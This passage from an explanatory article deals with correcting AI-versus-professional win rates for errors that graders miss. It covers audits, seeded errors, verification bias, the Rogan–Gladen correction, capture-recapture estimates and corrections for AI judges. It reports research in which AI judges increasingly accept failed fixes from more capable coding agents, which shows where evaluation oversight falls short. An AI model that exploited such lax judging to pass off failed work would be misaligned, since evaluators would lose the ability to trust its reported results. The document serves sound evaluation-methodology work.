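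Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly because AI models fail them. At least one of five models had failed each original question in at least one of four tries, and the researchers wanted failures that would look absurd to a human reader. The results therefore exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. They also don't cover tool use or longer projects, and an error such as miscounting mugs does no harm. Firms may learn more from the fact that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where giving models more time to reason helped much less than it did with text. An AI that summarises contracts reliably could still occasionally misread a floor plan or a scanned invoice.

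### When many clients rely on the same model

Copies of one AI model have the same training and tend to make the same mistake on the same question, whereas two accountants who misunderstand a tax rule will often misunderstand it in different ways. If a thousand shops ask the same model to draft a lease clause and the model gets the law wrong, most of them may end up with the same bad clause.

Sharing errors across clients can make losses more extreme without changing the average number of failures. Suppose each of 1,000 clients has a 1% chance of a severe failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten clients will have one in a typical year, and it would be extremely rare for more than 25 to. If the failures are completely shared, there is a 99% chance that no client has one and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases and each client faces the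 same risk, but an insurer or a consultancy serving all 1,000 could go bankrupt in the second case. Real failures will fall somewhere in between, because clients give a model different files and instructions, and its answers vary between runs. One advantage of shared errors is that the first client to discover the mistake can warn the others.

Buying from several AI companies reduces this risk only where their models fail on different tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, had eight models attempt 2,876 items three times each. On 461 items (16.0%), no model got the right answer in any run. A firm that used one of these models to check another's answers on those items would not have got the right answer from either. The count excludes GPT-6 Astra, which was added later and may have solved some of the items, and the benchmark does not test professional judgment.

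Running the same model twice can reveal the kind of lapse that Kelly and colleagues measured, because the model usually gets the question right and a second answer will usually differ from the wrong one. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, a second run won't reveal it. When an error would be serious, the second check needs to use something other than an AI's answer to the same question, such as a bank statement or a lawyer who looks up the case.

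Firms can also repeat an error by using AI in the same way for different clients. A month after the Australian refund, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a similar problem in Canada, where a Deloitte healthcare report for a provincial government cited several fake studies attributed to real researchers. The two reports don't show that the same model was at fault, and weak reference checking would explain both equally well.

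### When average preference is a sound guide

For a lot of work, the second term of the formula is too small to change the decision. Suppose a firm uses AI for product descriptions and the worst likely mistake costs $500 in refunds. With GPT-5's acceptance rate and a k of 5%, hidden errors would cost about $10 per task, leaving $44 of the $54 saving. A manager could sensibly rely on the win rate and the price in this case without knowing k.

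A task is low-stakes only if a failure would cost little compared with the saving, though, and small tasks save little. A quarter of GDPval's public tasks are worth less than about $94 in wages. If all the costs shrink in proportion, the saving on a $94 task is about $14, and at a k of 1% it disappears once a failure costs about $3,600. A short customer email costs little to write, but if it goes to a whole mailing list and promises a refund the firm doesn't owe, the mistake could easily cost more than $3,600.

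Preference is also a good guide when the client can see everything that matters. Someone choosing between two logos, or between two layouts for a slide whose figures are already checked, is judging what the client will care about. A firm can also choose on quality and price if it has good evidence that the AI's severe failures are no more common or damaging than its staff's. An audit of past work on the same kind of task could provide that evidence.

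The right deployment decision will often differ between tasks within one firm. A pharmacy could let AI write its staff newsletter because employees prefer the AI's version, but require a pharmacist to check every dosing instruction against the prescription, even if patients preferred the AI's wording nine times out of ten.

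## How to correct a win rate for missed errors

The most direct way to correct a win rate is to audit a sample of the comparisons for errors and ask the graders to judge them again. This doesn't require estimating how often graders notice errors. Other methods estimate those detection rates and use them to calculate how many errors the AI and the professionals each made.

### Auditing wins and losses

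The auditors draw a random sample of the comparisons the AI won and another of those it lost. They check both deliverables in each comparison against the reference files, with more time than the grader had and without knowing the verdict. The graders then see every error the auditors found and choose again. If a share q of the AI's wins become losses and a share p of its losses become wins, the corrected win rate is

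W(1 − q) + (1 − W)p

With a published win rate of 74%, q at 10% and p at 5%, this gives

0.74 × 0.90 + 0.26 × 0.05 ≈ 68%

The auditors need to check both deliverables because a hidden error in the AI's budget may not change the verdict if the person's budget has one too. They also need to sample both wins and losses. In this example, auditing only the wins would give a win rate of 66.6%. Auditing only the losses, as GDPval's severity study did, would give 75.3%, which is higher than the published score.

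In the main example from the model of missed errors, the AI's win rate was 58.1%, and about 11.7% of its wins and 2.6% of its losses were wrong. With those numbers, the formula gives 52.4%, which matches the model's win rate when every error is detected.

Even before an audit, the formula gives the share of wins that would have to be wrong to change a conclusion. If no losses are overturned, q must reach 32% to bring a 74% win rate down to 50%, and 41% to bring GPT-5.5's 84.9% down to 50%. If some losses are overturned too, q must be higher. An AI with a win rate in this range could therefore have a hidden decisive error in one win out of ten and still be well ahead.

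A small audit leaves a wide margin of error. If auditors overturn 10 of 100 wins, the true q could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. If p is zero, the corrected win rate is between 61% and 70%.

Auditors miss errors too. If they find only four fifths of the errors that would change a verdict, measured rates of 10% and 5% correspond to true rates of 12.5% and 6.25%, and the corrected win rate is 66.4% instead of 67.9%.

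### Choosing what to audit

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends random audits as the default whenever there is money for human checking. Auditors can check some kinds of work more often than others, as long as they know each item's chance of selection and weight the results to correct for it.

The weights can make a large difference. The researchers behind *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) had labelled the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark as consistent or faulty, and had reviewers recheck 90 of 1,400 labels. They deliberately took more from the categories they thought were faulty. The reviewers found two wrong labels, or 2.2% of the sample. But both came from a group of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers had seen 25, so the estimate for all 1,400 is

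(149 ÷ 1,400) × (2 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.85%

or about 12 wrong labels. The researchers don't treat this as an upper limit, because the groups in which reviewers found no errors could still contain some.

For a win rate, sampling wins and losses roughly in proportion to their numbers makes sense. Suppose auditors can check 200 comparisons, and W, q and p are 74%, 10% and 5% as before. Checking 100 wins and 100 losses gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, while checking 148 wins and 52 losses gives 3.9.

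Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found a bigger benefit when they simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 answers checked, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 points if every group got the same number of checks and 2.5 points if larger groups got more. Models' stated confidence was often too high, but this didn't bias the estimates because the researchers used it only to group the answers.

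In GDPval, nine comparisons per model share one human deliverable, so auditors should spread their sample over as many tasks as possible and group comparisons by task when calculating the margin of error. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% when the tasks were grouped by project.

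Fixing the size of the audit in advance also helps. Auditors who stop as soon as the result looks decisive are likely to stop when chance has skewed it. In 200 simulated audits, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every task, up to 3,000 tasks. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. An interval designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of them, but was wider on average.

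### When graders can declare ties

When a score counts ties as successes, as the 74% on Patwardhan and colleagues' poster does, q must be the share of wins and ties combined that become losses. Ties may be easier to overturn than wins, because a decisive error found on one side is enough to break them, so auditors should sample ties separately.

The table shows what an audit might do to GPT-5.2 Thinking's results. The verdict shares are OpenAI's, but the audit results are invented.

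| Original verdict | Share of comparisons | Win after audit | Tie after audit | Loss after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 49.8% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Tie | 21.1% | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Loss | 29.1% | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| **Corrected total** | | **47.3%** | **16.9%** | **35.8%** |

The share of clear wins falls by 2.5 points, while the win-or-tie rate falls by 6.7 points, from 70.9% to 64.2%.

A simpler calculation works for any treatment of ties. The auditor scores each verdict before and after the audit, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, then adds the average change to the published score. If, in 200 randomly chosen comparisons, 12 wins become losses, 6 ties become losses and 3 losses become wins, the changes add up to −12 − 3 + 3 = −12, or −0.06 per comparison, so the published score should come down by 6 points. For a win-or-tie rate, a tie scores 1 instead of 0.5.

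### The bias from checking only some results

An evaluator with a small budget might audit only the deliverables in which graders reported an error, which would create a problem that medical researchers call partial verification, or verification bias. In medicine, it arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than those who test negative.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a made-up example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

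| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan had picked up 50 of the 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling up the cancer count in each group to include the people who weren't biopsied gives about 117 cancers, of which the scan picked up 67, or 57%. This correction, from Begg and Greenes, assumes that nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy.

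The same arithmetic applies to graders. If they flag 100 of 500 AI deliverables, and auditors check most of the flagged ones but few of the others, the graders can appear to catch 91% of errors when they catch only 57%.

The corrected figure depends heavily on a few cases. If two instead of five of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found cancer, the estimate would have been 77%. With one it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. The unflagged deliverables therefore need a decent share of the audit, even though most will be fine. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* used a suitable design to screen children for rheumatic heart disease. Every child with a positive screening result had a full heart scan, and so did a random sample of those with negative results.

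### Planting the same errors in AI and human work

Seeding measures d_A and d_H directly. Researchers copy AI and human deliverables that auditors have found to be sound and plant the same error in the AI and human copies, for example by leaving December out of both budgets' totals. Each grader randomly receives either the original or the altered copy of a deliverable and compares it with the rival's work as usual. After giving a verdict, the grader lists any errors found. A planted error counts as noticed only if the grader identifies where it is and what is wrong. The originals show how often graders raise false alarms.

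Suppose graders notice 40 of 100 errors planted in AI work and 55 of 100 planted in human work. The estimates are then 40% for d_A and 55% for d_H, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points. These 200 planted errors are barely enough to show that graders notice errors at different rates in AI and human work.

The verdicts provide a check that doesn't depend on what graders write down. If the original AI deliverables win 60% of their comparisons and the altered ones win 36%, graders must have noticed about 40% of the errors, since 60% × (1 − 0.4) = 36%. This works only if graders always reject the AI deliverable when they notice the planted error, and the error doesn't make the work less attractive in other ways.

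Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Someone who changes a total on page 3 may forget that the same total appears on page 9, which leaves a contradiction for the grader to notice. Researchers also tend to keep errors they can prove. *EduPanel* planted 34 wrong scores but dropped eight, because the experts disagreed about the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Those are reasonable grounds, but natural errors that need outside knowledge are probably among the hardest to catch.

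Planted errors can also be harder to find than the AI's own. An AI that misreads an assignment usually makes several related mistakes, any of which might alert the grader, while a planted error may be the only flaw in careful work. A skilled researcher may also hide an error better than it would be hidden by accident.

Seeding matched errors also ignores the different mix of errors each side makes in practice. Researchers therefore need to audit natural errors to find how common each type is for each side, then weight the detection rates from seeding to match. For example, if graders catch 80% of slips and 30% of misreadings, the weighted detection rate is 70% for a side whose errors are four fifths slips and one fifth misreadings, and 40% for a side with the reverse mix.

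To calculate a detection rate, a project needs to record which errors were caught as well as which were planted. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) examined a project that had planted 69 errors in 47 synthetic Japanese care records. Only 22 of the care records had a usable final review, and the project had kept no independent record of which errors the checking had detected, so it couldn't calculate a detection rate.

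### From reported errors to actual errors

With the detection rates in hand, researchers can estimate how many errors there really are. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If graders report a decisive error in a share α of AI deliverables, notice a share d_A of real errors and raise false alarms on a share f_A of correct work, then

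a = (α − f_A) ÷ (d_A − f_A)

where a is the share of AI deliverables that really contain a decisive error. If graders report errors in 8% of deliverables, catch 40% of real ones and never raise a false alarm, the true share is 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 20%. If they also raise false alarms on 5% of correct work, it is only

(0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.40 − 0.05) ≈ 8.6%

More than half of the reported errors would then be false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the formula gives a negative number, so the assumed rates can't be right for this data.

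*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a corrected rate can depend on a few validation cases. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a false positive for one of 32 uninfected people. With those rates, the corrected estimate of HIV prevalence is 2.4%. If the earlier study had found no false positives, the estimate would have been about 5.7%, and with two it would have been below zero. A seeding study that includes only 32 error-free deliverables would have the same weakness.

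This correction requires graders to record whether they saw a decisive error in each deliverable. In the model's main example, they report errors in 8% of AI work and 7% of human work, and the AI wins 58.1% of comparisons. Putting these numbers into the model's formula for W and solving for s gives an underlying preference of 60%. If graders detect 40% of the AI's errors and 70% of the professionals', the true error shares are 20% for the AI and 10% for the professionals, and the win rate with full detection would be 52.4%.

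The two sides need separate detection rates. If researchers had used the average of 55% for both, they would have got a win rate of 56.7% and removed only about a quarter of the inflation. Edwards and colleagues also advise estimating the rates separately for each group in a comparison unless there is good reason to think they are equal.

Fiedler shows that applying the same grader error rates to both models can make a comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the AI judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared rates widened that deficit to 33.0 points. Using separate rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers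 from its wrong ones. When graders are that poor at noticing errors, auditing the work directly is a better use of time than statistically correcting their verdicts.

### Estimating what two auditors both missed

Two auditors can check the same work independently and use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors neither found. *Probabilities in Proofreading* (Polya, 1976) derived the method for misprints. If there are M errors and the auditors find each one with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they should find about Mp₁ and Mp₂ errors, with about Mp₁p₂ in common. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap therefore estimates M.

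Suppose one auditor finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two auditors found 16 different errors between them, so about four remain. Chapman's version of the formula, for small samples, gives 19.4 errors in total. The overlap also gives each auditor's detection rate. The auditor who found 12 errors caught 6 of the other's 10, or 60%, and the auditor who found 10 caught 6 of the other's 12, or 50%.

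The method can improve an audit of wins by accounting for errors the auditors missed. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that researchers can add up the counts from many separate items, so the estimate of 20 could represent the number of wins with a hidden decisive error among 100 audited wins. Then q is 20% instead of the 16% the auditors found, and with p at zero, the corrected win rate is 59.2% instead of 62.2%.

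The estimate assumes that the auditors find errors independently, and Polya calls this assumption essential. As with graders, the estimate is too low if both auditors miss the same hard errors. It can also be too high if the auditors work differently, such as when one recalculates the figures and the other reads the text, because they will then find fewer of the same errors.

Two auditors' counts can't show whether the assumption holds. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* makes the same point about counts of deaths from two registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of similar studies, recommends at least three sources. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for software inspections at four inspectors. Adding auditors allows tests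 for some kinds of dependence, but it can't reveal errors that all of them are bound to miss.

False alarms inflate the estimate because they add to one auditor's count but seldom to the overlap. If two of the 12 errors in the example were false alarms, the estimate should be about 17 instead of 20. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in wildlife surveys, where mistakes in reading an animal's DNA create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. The estimate also rises if auditors describe the same error in different words and fail to match the two descriptions. Missing one of the six shared errors this way raises it from 20 to 24.

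### Recent corrections for AI judges

Most recent work on correcting evaluations concerns AI judges. Researchers run the judge on every item, get human verdicts on a small sample and use them to correct the judge's score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts in the sample to the judge's overall score. The correction for ties above uses the same calculation. The paper proves that prediction-powered estimates vary less than Rogan–Gladen estimates in large samples.

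Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because the error rates it uses may hold for new work even when the true win rate changes, whereas q and p will not. Suppose graders give the AI 14% of the comparisons the person should win, and give the person 2% of those the AI should win. When the AI should win 52.4% of comparisons, q is about 12%. If a better AI should win 80% and graders make mistakes at the same rates, its published score is 81.2% and q is 3.4%. Correcting that score with the old q and p would give 72%, 8 points too low.

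This advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change from one AI to the next. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested judges on 35 versions of a coding agent, using software tests to show which fixes worked. The judges accepted failed fixes from more capable agents more often than failed fixes from weaker agents on the same tasks. Correcting a new version's score with error rates measured on an old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that a correction with one fixed set of error rates was wrong by up to 24.5 points, while random audits of each agent's own work kept the bias below 0.3 points.

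Human graders could catch a different share of the errors in GPT-5.5's work than they did in GPT-5's, so it is safer to audit each new model.

AI judges may not save much human work either. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with a judge on a text benchmark. They found only six pairings where correcting the judge would have taken fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers, and none on a benchmark with images. Most judges accepted right answers, but several also accepted many wrong ones. Li found that adding a judge's verdicts to an audit of 80 coding tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%.

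All these methods correct the judge towards the human verdicts, so they remove the graders' own missed errors only if the verdicts in the human sample are audited.

### How many tasks it takes to rule out a rare failure

The true rate of catastrophic failures can be above zero even when an audit finds none. If the rate is r, the chance of finding none in n independent tasks is (1 − r)ⁿ. For the 220 tasks in GDPval's public set, this chance falls below 5% only when r is above about 1.4%, so a clean audit of all 220 would leave any rate up to about 1.4% plausible. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tasks.

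| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Tasks needed if none fail | Tasks needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 60 | About 90 |
| 1% | About 300 | About 470 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model aren't equivalent to 1,980 separate tasks, because a model that fails one attempt at a task may be more likely to fail other attempts at it. Testing on GDPval's full set of 1,320 tasks could rule out failure rates above about 0.23%.

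These numbers also hold only if auditors recognise every catastrophic failure. If they recognise half, a clean audit of 220 tasks rules out only failure rates above 2.7%.

Comparing the AI with professionals takes more work because both sides need an audit. To have a good chance of telling a severe failure rate of 0.6% from one of 0.1%, auditors would have to check well over 2,000 deliverables from each side. Checking a deliverable thoroughly can cost as much as redoing the task, which Patwardhan and colleagues put at $361 on average. At that price, 3,000 audits would cost about $1.1 million. A developer might afford that but a small firm could not, so it makes sense for developers or industry bodies to run these audits and publish the results by occupation.

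### What to report beside a win rate

Fiedler's checklist for AI judges asks researchers to say whether a score is corrected, how they measured the judge's error rates and what their intervals cover, and to weaken their claims when the judge performs poorly. Most of this applies to human graders too. A published win rate should come with:

- the shares of wins, ties and losses, and how long graders spent on each comparison
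- the number of comparisons audited in each group, how the auditors chose them, and how many verdicts changed
- the corrected win rate, with an interval calculated by task
- detection and false alarm rates for AI and human work separately or, if nobody has measured them, the corrected win rate under several plausible values
- the number of severe failures found and the number of deliverables checked, for both sides.

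A developer can report the correction in a few sentences. With invented audit results, it could write that graders preferred its model's work or declared a tie in 74% of comparisons (60% wins and 14% ties). Auditors then checked 200 comparisons, each from a different task, and overturned 15 of 148 wins and ties and 3 of 52 losses. The corrected rate is 68%, with a range of 64% to 72%. The auditors found no catastrophic failures in the 200 AI deliverables, but the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 1.5%.
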